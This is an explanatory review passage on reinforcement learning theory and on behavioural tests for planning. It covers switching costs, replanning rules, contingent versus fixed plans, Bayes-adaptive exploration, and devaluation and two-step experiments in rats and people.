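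Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduced the growth in the number of policy switches from log T to log log T and proved that no algorithm with regret of order √T can do better. As T grows from a million steps to a trillion, log T doubles from 13.8 to 27.6, while log log T rises only from 2.6 to 3.3. But their regret bound is about √S times that of Bai's simpler version. *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm with near-optimal regret, logarithmic switching and a short burn-in, the initial period before the guarantee takes effect.

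The simplest case is a bandit problem, which has several actions with unknown average rewards and no states to move between. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that even if the agent loses a fixed amount of reward each time it changes action, the best achievable regret in the long run stays the same. The agent can group its trials of each action into long blocks, so the losses from switching become negligible.

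According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from stored data, current algorithms still change their policy at almost every step, although about log T changes would be enough under certain conditions.

These totals also don't show how long each stretch of bad play lasts. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows that in single runs of algorithms that use the doubling rule, these stretches get longer and longer, even late in learning. This happens because the agent has to check from time to time that an apparently bad action really is bad. If it has taken that action 50 times, the doubling rule can make it take the action 50 more times before it reconsiders, and the next check can last for 100.

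The alternative is to re-plan when a count has grown by a fraction f(t) that shrinks with time. With f(t) = 1/√t, the fraction after a million steps is 0.001. If the agent has tried an action 50 times, it re-plans after one more attempt, since 51 is more than 0.1% above 50. If it has tried the action 100,000 times, it waits for about 100 more. This works because a single trial of a poorly known action greatly narrows its range of plausible values, and often rules it out. The worst-case regret grows at the same rate, but the loss in the T steps after such a trial begins is now proportional to log T instead of T. These guarantees hold only in the long run and under some technical conditions, but the experiments also show shorter bad stretches within reasonable running times. So even in an unchanging world, it helps to re-plan soon after an informative observation.

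None of this work on schedules was designed for local changes. Bai's method gives recent observations more weight than a plain average does. In the example with rewards of 4, 1 and 2, if episodes last ten steps and there are 1,000 old observations, its estimate would fall below 2 after 106 new ones, ignoring its exploration bonus. But it is still a form of Q-learning, so it corrects its estimates only for the states it revisits. The guarantee would also no longer apply.

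### Planning only one step ahead

An agent can also save computing time by planning only a little at each step. Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies*, proved that this can be as good as solving the whole model. Their agent stores a value for every state, starting with values that are certainly too high. At each step it uses its model only to look one move ahead from its current state. It takes the action that looks best, and lowers that state's stored value if the calculation gives a smaller number.

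Efroni and his co-authors first prove the result for an agent with a correct model. If a stored value is too high, the agent is drawn towards that state, finds out, and lowers the value. They show that the reward it can expect to lose in an episode is at most the amount by which it can expect to lower its stored values during that episode. There are S states and H steps in an episode, so there are SH stored values. Each starts at no more than H and can't fall below zero. The total expected loss is therefore at most

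SH × H = SH²

however long the agent runs. With 100 states and ten steps, it can expect to lose no more than 10,000 units of reward over any number of episodes.

When the agent must also learn its model, its regret grows as √(HSAT), apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. The computing time per episode falls by a factor of S, the number of states, so in a world of 100 states the agent does about a hundredth of the computation.

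The proof requires a finite world that stays the same, and the agent updates its model only at the end of each episode. The proof also requires that stored values never rise, and this requirement causes the most trouble when part of the world changes. If a reward goes up or a shortcut opens, the true values rise, but the agent always keeps the smaller of the old and new values. It may therefore never use the shortcut, even if its model records it correctly. If a reward goes down, the stored values can fall too, but only in states the agent visits again, so the change spreads slowly to earlier states, much as it does in Q-learning.

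The grid experiments by van Seijen and colleagues include a similar agent, but without the rule that values can only fall. It learned a model and updated only the value of its current state at each step. On a single task, it lost about 10,250 training steps, not much worse than the full planner's 7,300. After a local change, it lost 1,720 steps while the full planner lost none, so the main benefit of full planning appeared only when something changed.

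### Can pausing help in a changing world?

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can wait. They studied agents that learn while their environment changes. In their example, a recommendation system has two items to offer, and the user's preference will switch from one to the other at an unknown time. If the system shifts towards the second item too early, it loses reward before the switch, and if it shifts too late, it loses reward afterwards.

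In one study, a model-free agent forecasts how the values of its actions will change, improves its policy towards the forecast for a while, and then holds the policy still before making a new forecast. The study's upper bound on the agent's total loss is lowest when this pause is longer than zero. In experiments in three changing environments, agents that paused also earned more reward than agents that updated continuously.

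The benefit of pausing policy updates is a real but narrow exception to the idea that more frequent updates are always better. A lower upper bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is lower, so much of the evidence comes from the experiments. The analysis also assumes that the world doesn't change too abruptly. Above all, the agent keeps collecting data during the pause and only stops moving its policy towards a forecast that may be wrong. If the recommendation system's rewards had no noise, it wouldn't need the forecast. It could offer the first item until the first disappointing result and then switch, as the ideal agent would.

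### Keeping a plan while its predictions hold

An agent has reason to re-plan when its model has changed or when it has reached a state its plan did not allow for. In a deterministic world, if each step turns out exactly as the model predicted, neither has happened, so a new plan would be no better than the rest of the old one.

The blocked corridor shows how much planning this can save. A robot that updates after every step but re-plans only when a prediction fails makes one plan at the start. Its first five predictions come true and the sixth fails. The robot then records the barrier and makes a second plan, which takes it five steps back and 20 steps around with no more failed predictions. It reaches the goal in 31 steps, the same as the ideal robot, but makes two plans instead of 31.

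With noisy dynamics and a learned model, predictions are never exactly right, so the agent has to decide how large an error to tolerate before replanning. *Acting upon Imagination* (Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica, 2021) compares four tests for this. In the first, the agent checks whether the latest prediction error is larger than the errors usually seen just after planning. In the second, it checks whether the new state lies within the range its model predicted as likely. In the other two, it recalculates the outcome of the remaining actions from its current state, then compares either the predicted states or the predicted rewards with those in the original plan. This takes much less computing than making a new plan, for which the agent has to evaluate thousands of action sequences.

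In a task where a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps, an agent that re-planned at every step scored 178.8 on average. An agent that re-planned every ten steps made 20 plans and scored 129.3. An agent that used the test based on predicted rewards to decide when to re-plan made 18 plans and scored 174.5. The last two agents planned about equally often, so the difference in their scores came from when they planned.

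The agent can skip less re-planning on harder tasks. When it had to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run, its average score fell from about 12,800 to 9,200 if it re-planned only every second step, and to 6,100 if it re-planned every third. With the reward test, it re-planned at 66% of the steps and scored about 11,600. Scores varied so much between runs that this small drop from 12,800 could be chance.

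Remonda and colleagues report that their tests save between 20% and 80% of the computation with an acceptable loss of reward. This assessment is a little generous, because their main comparison uses the best of ten runs. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the best run with the reward test scored −51.5, close to the −49.3 of constant re-planning, although the agent re-planned at only 12% of the steps. On average, the reward test scored considerably worse than constant re-planning, at −85.7 against −56.9.

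These agents also retrained their models only between episodes, like the third robot in the corridor. When a prediction failed, they planned again with the same model. Replanning is enough if the cause was a slip or a small error that built up over several steps. But if a barrier was the cause, the agent would detect the failed prediction each time, make a new plan, and push again. To get the full benefit, it would have to correct its model before replanning.

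None of the four tests would detect that a better route has opened while the current plan still works. Suppose the robot is two steps into the long route when it sees through a window that the barrier has gone. Every prediction in its current plan still holds, so the tests would not make it stop. It would walk the remaining 18 steps, although going back and through the corridor would take 12.

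## Is an agent that always acts on its latest model optimal?

An agent that always acts on its latest model is not necessarily optimal. It can correct its model after every observation, re-plan at every step, and still miss reward that a better planner would collect, because it ignores what it will observe later. It may compare fixed sequences of actions instead of planning how to react to what it sees. It may also treat its current estimates as settled when one more observation could change them.

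### Fixed sequences and contingent plans

Suppose a robot can either take a safe option, which gives a reward of 0.7 and ends the run, or enter a passage that leads to two doors. One door has a reward of 1 behind it and the other has nothing, and the reward changes sides at random from run to run. A lamp in the passage lights up on the side with the reward. The robot's model describes all of this correctly.

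Van Seijen and colleagues describe an ideal agent that considers every possible sequence of actions. Taken literally, this description means the agent values "passage, left door" and "passage, right door" at 0.5 each, so it takes the safe 0.7. But the plan "passage, then the door the lamp marks" is worth 1. This plan is contingent, meaning that later actions depend on what the agent observes.

This robot never enters the passage, so it never gets to see the lamp, re-plan, and open the correct door. If the safe option's reward were only 0.4, the robot would enter the passage expecting 0.5, re-plan when it saw the lamp, and get 1. It therefore chooses wrongly whenever the safe reward is between 0.5 and 1. With ten doors, each fixed sequence would have an expected reward of 0.1, and the robot would choose wrongly for any safe reward between 0.1 and 1.

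The two scores differ in the order of averaging and choosing:

max over a of E[reward of a] ≤ E[max over a of the reward of a, given the observation]

On the left the robot picks a door and then averages over the two positions of the prize, which gives ½. On the right it picks a door separately for each position of the lamp and then averages, which gives 1.

Value iteration uses the second order, because it treats "in the passage with the left lamp on" as a state with its own value. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, notes that methods of this family consider only single actions, never whole action sequences. They produce a policy, which he calls a plan "completely conditioned by current input". The planner that van Seijen and colleagues tested in their grid used value iteration, so it would enter the passage. The fault is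 in their verbal definition and in MPC controllers that optimise a fixed sequence.

There are far more contingent plans than fixed sequences of actions. With two actions and two possible observations after each, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions, but a contingent plan specifies an action for each of 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ such plans. A planner can avoid listing them all by building a tree with 4¹⁰, or about a million, end points and working backwards from those.

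### An option the agent has never tried

Value iteration doesn't help with the other problem. Suppose an agent has ten steps, doesn't discount, and can choose between two options. The known option gives a reward of 0.6 per step. The untried one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The agent's average estimate for the untried option is 0.5, so if it plans with that estimate, it takes the known option ten times and collects a total reward of 6, without observing anything that would change its choice.

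An agent that tries the unknown option once does better. Half the time, the option gives a reward of 1, so the agent keeps choosing it and gets 10 in total. Otherwise, the agent gets nothing on the first step and 0.6 on each of the other nine, for a total of 5.4. The average is 7.7. Trying the unknown option lowers the expected reward on the first step by 0.1, but the information it provides raises the expected reward over the next nine steps by 1.8.

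The first agent went wrong by acting on a point estimate, a single number used in place of its full beliefs. Under its model, the untried option gives a reward of 0.5 every time, so there would be nothing to learn from trying it.

The value of trying the other option depends on how much future the agent has left. With one step left, the agent should take the known option. With two, trying the other is better, with an expected total reward of 1.3 versus 1.2. In an endless task with discount factor γ, trying it is better whenever γ is above 1/3.

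### The shortcut maze

Sutton's experiments with Dyna agents show the same problem in a world that changes. He compared three versions of Dyna, each with ten imagined steps for every real one, on a task where the agent had to walk around a barrier to reach a goal. After 3,000 steps, he opened a shorter way past the barrier and left the old route as it was. Two versions kept to the long route for the rest of the experiment. Their models still contained a wall where the opening was, so more planning would only have confirmed the old route.

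The third version, Dyna-Q+, found the shortcut. In its updates it adds a bonus to the reward for each action:

ε√n

Here n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and ε is a small constant. The imagined updates also include the bonus, so planning propagates it back through the value estimates as if it were real reward. The agent can therefore take many steps just to test one distant action.

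Suppose one of two options gives 0.6 more reward per step than the other, and ε is 0.01. The bonus for the worse option reaches 0.6 after 3,600 steps without a try, so the agent tries it about once every 3,600 steps and loses 0.6 each time. In a world that never changes, these tests are wasted. Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. Sutton suggested that a further learning process could adjust ε to how changeable the world is.

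When Sutton instead blocked a short route and opened a longer one, Dyna-Q+ and the same agent without the bonus both found the new route after about 800 steps. An agent that follows its usual path will run into a new wall, but it may never notice a new opening.

### A model can fit all the data and still be wrong

The same mistake can last forever in a world that never changes. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, studied an agent with a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. At each step it selects the model that makes its past observations most probable, and takes the action prescribed for that model. They proved that the agent settles on a model P̂ that satisfies

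P̂(s′|s,π(s)) = P(s′|s,π(s)) for all s and s′

where P is the truth and π is the policy the agent ends up with. The model correctly predicts the results of the agent's own choices. The theorem promises nothing about the actions it doesn't take, so the policy may be worse than the best one.

For example, suppose a known option succeeds 60% of the time, and the agent's models say a new option succeeds either 90% or 30% of the time. The true rate is 90%, and the agent tries the new option first. A failure is seven times as likely under the 30% model, while a success is only three times as likely under the 90% model. A failure on either of the first two tries therefore makes the agent adopt the 30% model and switch to the known option. The agent then never switches back, because the known option's results fit both models equally well. It has at least a 19% chance of settling on the worse option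 in this way.

If the true success rate were 30% and a lucky start suggested 90%, the agent would keep choosing the new option until failures corrected the estimate. Only errors that make an option look too bad will persist. According to *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this biases the estimates towards models in which the best policy earns less than it really would.

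In 1982 Kumar and Becker proposed a bias in the opposite direction, toward models that predict more reward. Its weight shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but slowly enough to keep the agent from settling too early. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) added a similar bias to DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. DreamerV3's average score over 26 Atari games rose from 97 to 153, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100.

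This average is weak evidence of better exploration, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the mean score rose from 894 to 1,676, but the median was 100 for both versions.

### A stronger ideal

An agent can take account of what it will learn by planning over its beliefs as well as the state of the world. A belief, b, assigns a probability to each possible model. The Bayes-adaptive agent chooses actions by solving

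V(s,b) = max over a of E[r + γV(s′,b′)]

where b′ is the belief after the next observation. This is the equation behind value iteration, with the belief added to the state. Its solution is the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward given the agent's initial beliefs.

In the ten-step problem, the agent can have only three beliefs: undecided, certain that the new option yields 1, and certain that it yields 0. With nine steps left, the two certain beliefs are worth 9 and 5.4 respectively, so trying the new option on the first step is worth ½(1 + 9) + ½(0 + 5.4) = 7.7.

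| How the agent plans | Two doors | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequences, average estimates | 0.7 | 6 |
| Contingent plans, average estimates | 1 | 6 |
| Contingent plans, changing beliefs | 1 | 7.7 |

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes how an agent can represent its beliefs in a small world. A Bayes-adaptive agent keeps the same counts of outcomes as an ordinary model-based agent. The ordinary agent plans only with the resulting proportions, while the Bayes-adaptive agent also uses the totals, which determine how much new observations could still change those proportions.

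*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example in which acting on the latest estimate is not optimal. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 chooses repeatedly between a certain payment of 0.5 and an option that pays 1 with an unknown probability. It began by considering all probabilities equally likely, and has since seen 16 successes and 18 failures. Its average estimate of the probability is 17/36, or about 0.47, so an agent acting on that estimate takes the certain payment. The Bayes-optimal choice is the uncertain option, which has a slightly higher expected total (10.088 against 10.084).

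### Why exact planning is out of reach

For some bandit problems, including this one, the best choice can be computed efficiently. In most other problems, the number of beliefs grows too fast for this. If every action can lead to any of S states, the agent may have to consider about Sᵗ combinations of state and belief t steps ahead. With 100 states and ten steps, that is 10²⁰. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) calls the exact solution intractable even for tiny state spaces. There may be infinitely many possible beliefs, and each prediction has to average over every model the agent still considers possible.

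Exploration bonuses can serve as a substitute that takes little computation. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski derived them from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty and tested them in mazes with movable barriers.

Guez and colleagues' 2012 algorithm, BAMCP, approximates the Bayes-optimal choice more directly. It builds a search tree whose branches are possible sequences of actions and observations. Before each real action, it repeats four steps as often as time allows:

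1. Draw one model at random from the current belief.
2. Simulate a run in that model. At each point in the tree, take the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n), where Q is the average total reward in earlier simulations, N counts visits to that point, n counts how often the search tried the action there, and c is a constant.
3. On leaving the tree, add one new point to it and finish the run with a simple default policy.
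4. Update the averages along the path.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average.

BAMCP never updates the belief during a simulation, because the search tree already separates the models by the rewards they produce. In the ten-step problem, the new option pays 1 in half of the sampled models and 0 in the other half. On the branch where the agent has tried the option and received 1, every simulation comes from a model in which it pays 1, so the search learns to keep choosing it. On the branch where the option paid 0, the search learns to go back to the known option. The estimated value of trying the new option approaches 7.7.

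Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP gets as close as desired to the Bayes-optimal choice with enough simulations, but they give no guarantee for a limited number. In a maze with 264 states, it scored 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier result and 195 for a version of Q-learning. In a problem with only nine states, it barely beat an algorithm that uses exploration bonuses, 387.6 to 386. BAMCP also depends on sensible initial beliefs, and it earned less in a larger test when it started with wrong ones.

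### A test with real data

In 2014 Guez and colleagues tried BAMCP on records of 8,124 real mushrooms. The agent sees the attributes of one mushroom at a time and decides whether to eat it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring a mushroom. If the agent initially believes that a mushroom is equally likely to be edible or poisonous, the expected reward for eating one is −5. An agent that acted only on this expectation would ignore every mushroom and never learn to tell them apart. BAMCP earned a positive total reward without any initial examples, even though its statistical assumptions didn't match the data.

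Thompson sampling, which takes less computation, did worse with the same assumptions. At each step, the agent draws one model from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. Guez and colleagues illustrate one weakness of this method with a robot that starts in the middle of a corridor and knows there is a reward at one end, but not which end. The robot may turn round each time it draws a new model, so it wanders at random. If the ends are ten cells away, it takes 100 steps on average to reach one, while the Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and reaches an end in ten.

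### Even a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, plans using Bayesian beliefs about every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives more weight to environments generated by shorter programs, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward over all the futures those environments allow. No computer can carry out the full calculation.

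Even AIXI may fail to find the best policy. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some initial beliefs make it stop exploring. If it starts out convinced enough that departing from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever, it follows that policy as long as the policy brings in some reward, and so never makes the observation that would prove it wrong.

Ordinary beliefs can produce a milder version of this effect. In the choice between a certain 0.5 and an uncertain option, the Bayes-optimal agent gives up on the uncertain option if its first two tries fail, and then learns nothing more about it. If the option succeeds 90% of the time, the agent wrongly abandons it about 1% of the time. An agent that acts on its average estimate, and tries the uncertain option whenever the two look equal, does so about 11% of the time.

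Given its beliefs and discount factor, the Bayes-optimal agent is right to stop, because it expects further tries to lose more reward than they gain. Algorithms such as UCRL2 keep testing because they are designed for low regret over an unlimited future. Beliefs also matter when the world can change. A Bayes-adaptive agent that assigns zero probability to change would miss the shortcut in Sutton's maze, because it would have no reason to recheck a wall it had already found.

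### What the simpler ideal can still measure

After the first try in the ten-step problem, the Bayes-adaptive agent and the agent that acts on its average estimate make the same choices, because there is nothing left to learn. They also agree whenever no further observation could change the agent's decisions, provided the simpler agent uses contingent plans. With such plans, the simpler agent remains a sound standard for how well an agent uses the information it already has, but a poor one for how well it seeks information.

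The test by van Seijen and colleagues measures only how well an agent uses information, because every agent observes the change before the evaluation begins. An agent that would never have found the shortcut in Sutton's maze could still get a perfect score.

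## How is model-based behaviour detected in animals and people?

Psychologists test for planning by changing a reward's value or the route to it, then checking whether an animal or person chooses differently before relearning by trial and error. The LoCA test, which van Seijen and colleagues designed for learning algorithms, follows the same logic. Rats and people often pass such tests, but several mechanisms other than planning can produce the same choices.

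### Learning a maze without a reward

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists believed that learning only strengthens the connection between what an animal senses and what it does next. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard that links incoming signals to outgoing responses. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn a map of their surroundings instead.

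In 1930 Tolman and Honzik tested three groups of hungry rats in a maze of T-shaped junctions. One group found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. Another never found food and improved little. The third group first found food on the eleventh day. *Tell me why*, a review of memory research, reports that these rats caught up with the first group and then ran even faster. Tolman called this latent learning, because the rats had been learning the maze without showing it.

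A Q-learning robot could not have done this, because ten days without reward would leave all its estimates at zero. It would start day eleven no better than an untrained robot. One weakness of the experiment is that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward, so even the unfed rats had some reason to learn the way.

Tolman's other famous demonstration has held up less well. In 1946 he and his colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Many rats took a path that pointed towards the food. In their 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves found that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. To choose the right shortcut, a rat would have to predict where an untried path leads, as the ideal agent can, whereas latent learning requires only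 knowledge of paths the rat has already walked.

### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal considers the outcome of an action when deciding whether to take it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard design. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food of a different flavour. The experimenter then takes the rat away from the levers, feeds it one of the foods and makes it ill. Finally, the rat can press either lever again, but neither delivers food.

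The test must withhold the food, because otherwise the rat could learn by trial and error to stop pressing the lever for the food that had made it ill. Without food, the rat can prefer the other lever only by combining two things it learned separately: which food each lever brings and which food is now bad. A model-free learner has stored only how rewarding each press was in the past, so it should press both levers equally.

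Adams and Dickinson published a classic version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The researchers then paired one of the foods with illness. Rats pressed less when the earned food had been paired with illness than when the free food had, so they had linked the lever to a particular food. A year later, Adams found that practice can remove this sensitivity. Rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back, but those trained with 500 kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

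In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) tested devaluation in hungry men. The men chose between symbols on a screen, some of which delivered sips of chocolate milk or tomato juice through a tube. After 150 choices, each man ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until he refused more. He then chose again without receiving either drink. The 14 men with usable data immediately chose the symbol for the other food more often than the symbol for the food they were full of.

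When a rat or a person keeps choosing the devalued option, the devaluation test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak planning. The test also measures behaviour only after learning has finished.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that measures both model-based and model-free influences on choice while people are still learning. On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and for B the percentages are reversed. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. The transition probabilities never change, but the chances of payment drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

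Suppose a person chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits A for the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner instead values the blue screen more and switches to B, which usually leads there.

For example, suppose both screens are worth 0.5, and each learner moves its estimates a fifth of the way towards each new result. After the win, the model-free learner values A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, so it repeats A. The planner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.6 and works out

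A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

A loss on the blue screen has the opposite effect. The planner sticks with A because it has less reason to go to that screen, while the model-free learner lowers its estimate of A's value and switches.

| Last trial | Planner's next first choice | Model-free learner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
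| Rare transition, win | Switch | Repeat |
| Common transition, loss | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, loss | Repeat | Switch |

Real choices also depend on earlier trials and on chance, so researchers compare how often people repeat their first choice in each of the four cases. A win should make a model-free learner more likely to repeat the choice after either kind of transition, but should make a planner less likely to repeat it after a rare one.

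Daw and colleagues had 17 people each do 201 trials of the task. On average, people were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the transition also affected their choices, as planning predicts. The effect of a win was reliably positive in 14 of the 17 people, and the effect of planning was positive in 10.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each person runs both methods and acts on a weighted average of their values:

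Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a)

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39. A mixture of the two methods fitted the choices better than either method alone. People could have blended the methods on every trial, so a weight of 0.39 does not mean that they planned on 39% of trials.

Brain scans also showed a mixture of model-based and model-free signals. Neuroscientists had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free prediction errors, the differences between the reward a person expected and what happened. If a separate model-free system produced this activity, the activity should not have reflected the task's transition probabilities, even in people who planned. Daw and colleagues found that it reflected planned values too, and more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. In a simpler analysis of the start of each trial,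 the effect of planning was not significant on average, but it again varied with how much planning each person's choices showed. These results count against the idea that the brain has two cleanly separate systems, which was the starting point for van Seijen and colleagues.

### Do the tests agree?

If devaluation and the two-step task measure the same ability, people who plan more in one should do better in the other. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) tested this online with 90 people in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. They played two simplified two-step games in random alternation, one for gold coins and one for silver, and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the researchers told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then had ten chances to play each game, without seeing the results.

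The researchers scored sensitivity to devaluation as the number of plays for the valuable coin minus the number for the worthless one. Many people scored 10, the maximum, and many others scored 0, because they kept paying to play for worthless coins as often as for valuable ones. Each one-standard-deviation increase in model-based learning was associated with a score 1.26 points higher. The strength of model-free learning made no detectable difference.

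This suggests that people who kept playing for worthless coins planned too little, not that they had unusually strong habits. Most of them probably understood that the coins were worthless. When people could collect coins by clicking on them, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, and their performance was unrelated to their sensitivity in the main test.

In the first experiment, the colour of the screen's border showed which coin was available, so a participant could have skipped the worthless game without using anything learned about the symbols. Gillan and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 95 people, in which both coins belonged to the same game and people had to choose the symbol that usually led to the coin they could still use. Again, model-based learning predicted sensitivity to devaluation and model-free learning did not.

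The agreement is modest. Judging by the reported test statistics, the measure of model-based learning in the first experiment accounts for only about 9% of the differences in sensitivity between people. Some of the rest must be measurement error, because 200 noisy choices give only a rough estimate of how much one person plans.

Friedel and colleagues found a stronger relationship in the 13 men who completed both of their tasks, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two measures. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. When they used the fitted weight w instead, the correlation was 0.50, which was statistically significant only because they had decided in advance to test only for a positive correlation. They also found no relationship between devaluation and model-free learning. They point out that their participants had little practice, so habits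 may have had no chance to form.

### Model-free strategies that look like planning

Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that people pass them by planning. Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of agent on the two-step task and found that some made the same pattern of choices as a planner without predicting the consequences of any action.

Planning brings no advantage in the original two-step task, where a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, because the transitions and rewards are so random. People may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained the task's structure, but animals have little reason to. Researchers who adapt the task for animals therefore need to make good choices earn more reward. Akam and colleagues studied a version with 80% common transitions and no choice at the second step. One second-step screen gave a reward 80%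 of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

However, the new version made the model-free agent seem to plan by taking transitions into account, although it had no information about them. The agent was most likely to repeat a choice it already strongly preferred, which was usually the better choice. Better choices lead more often to wins after common transitions and losses after rare ones, so these outcomes tended to come just before a repetition without causing it. This false sign of planning disappeared when the analysis also accounted for the agent's tendency to repeat better choices.

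The other problem is harder to fix. If green and blue take turns as the better screen, an agent can learn four fixed rules:

- after a win on green, choose A
- after a win on blue, choose B
- after a loss on green, choose B
- after a loss on blue, choose A

Ordinary model-free learning can acquire these rules if the agent's description of its state includes where the last trial ended and whether the agent won. The agent then forms a habit of switching to B after choosing A and winning on blue, which is also what a planner would do. Experimenters can distinguish this agent from a planner by testing whether earlier trials affect its choice, because the habit depends only on the most recent one.

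A more sophisticated agent keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better. If it starts undecided, one win on blue raises the probability that blue is better to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. It then follows a fixed rule, such as "if blue is probably better, choose B". This agent won as often as the planner, and its choices depended on earlier trials in almost the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to simulated data, but they had 10 sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas an experiment with people usually has about 200 trials per person.

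Akam and colleagues don't think that this explains most of the human results, because people learn the task's structure from the instructions and have little time in 200 trials to discover such rules. The risk is greater with animals, which often train for thousands of trials, and with highly practised people. A demanding second task normally makes people's choices less model-based, but after extensive practice it no longer does. Akam and colleagues suggest that by then people may have replaced planning with fixed responses.

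Conversely, Dezfouli and Balleine argued that a planner can look model-free if it chooses whole sequences of actions. Suppose a person decides in advance on "left, then left", ignores the unexpected screen that appears in between, and wins. Every win looks the same in the original task, so the person learns only that "left, then left" led to money. Repeating the sequence then looks like model-free learning.

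Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, changed the rewards to separate these explanations. Each final choice earned between −5 and 5 points, instead of a win or nothing. This encourages people to see each final choice as a separate outcome with its own value. A planner that chooses sequences would then take the more common route to a good outcome, even after reaching it by a rare transition. In two experiments, people showed signs of planning with sequences, but also of model-free learning that sequences could not explain.

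A planner can also look model-free if it updates its transition model too quickly. In the worked example, the planner kept its estimate of the chance that A leads to blue at 30%. If the rare transition instead moves this estimate more than about 57% of the way towards 100%, the estimate rises above 70%, and the planner repeats A after the rare win, as a model-free learner would. Akam and colleagues also found in simulations that fast learning about transitions weakened the usual sign of planning. The standard analysis thus works best for a planner that treats the transition probabilities as settled.

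### Stored predictions of future states

An agent can also pass both devaluation and the two-step task with a method that lies between planning and model-free learning. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a table of predictions about which states will follow. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition:

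M(s,s′) = the expected discounted number of future visits to s′, starting from s

The predictions assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. The value of a state is then the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward in the state visited:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)R(s′)

The agent can learn M much as a model-free method learns values, by correcting the prediction for each state after every step. It doesn't have to look ahead one step at a time when it chooses.

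Suppose a person sees two sequences of pictures. Picture 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which pays 10. Picture 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays 1. The person then sees only the later part of each sequence, with one of two changes:

- The rewards change places, so picture 5 pays 1 and picture 6 pays 10. The successor representation still correctly predicts that 1 leads to 5 and 2 leads to 6. With the new rewards, it immediately gives picture 2 the higher value.
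- The transitions change, so picture 3 now leads to 6 and picture 4 leads to 5. The agent corrects its predictions for pictures 3 and 4, but its stored prediction for picture 1 still points to 5. It therefore keeps preferring picture 1, although picture 2 is now better.

A planner that combines single steps into a sequence succeeds in both cases, while a model-free learner fails in both. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with this design and reports that researchers had traditionally taken success in either case as a sign of model-based learning.

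In 2017, psychologists gave this test to 58 people, whose preferences adjusted more after the rewards changed than after the transitions changed. After the transitions changed, people still did better than the successor representation alone would allow, and they took longer to answer. A mixture of stored predictions and planning could explain these results, but neither could alone.

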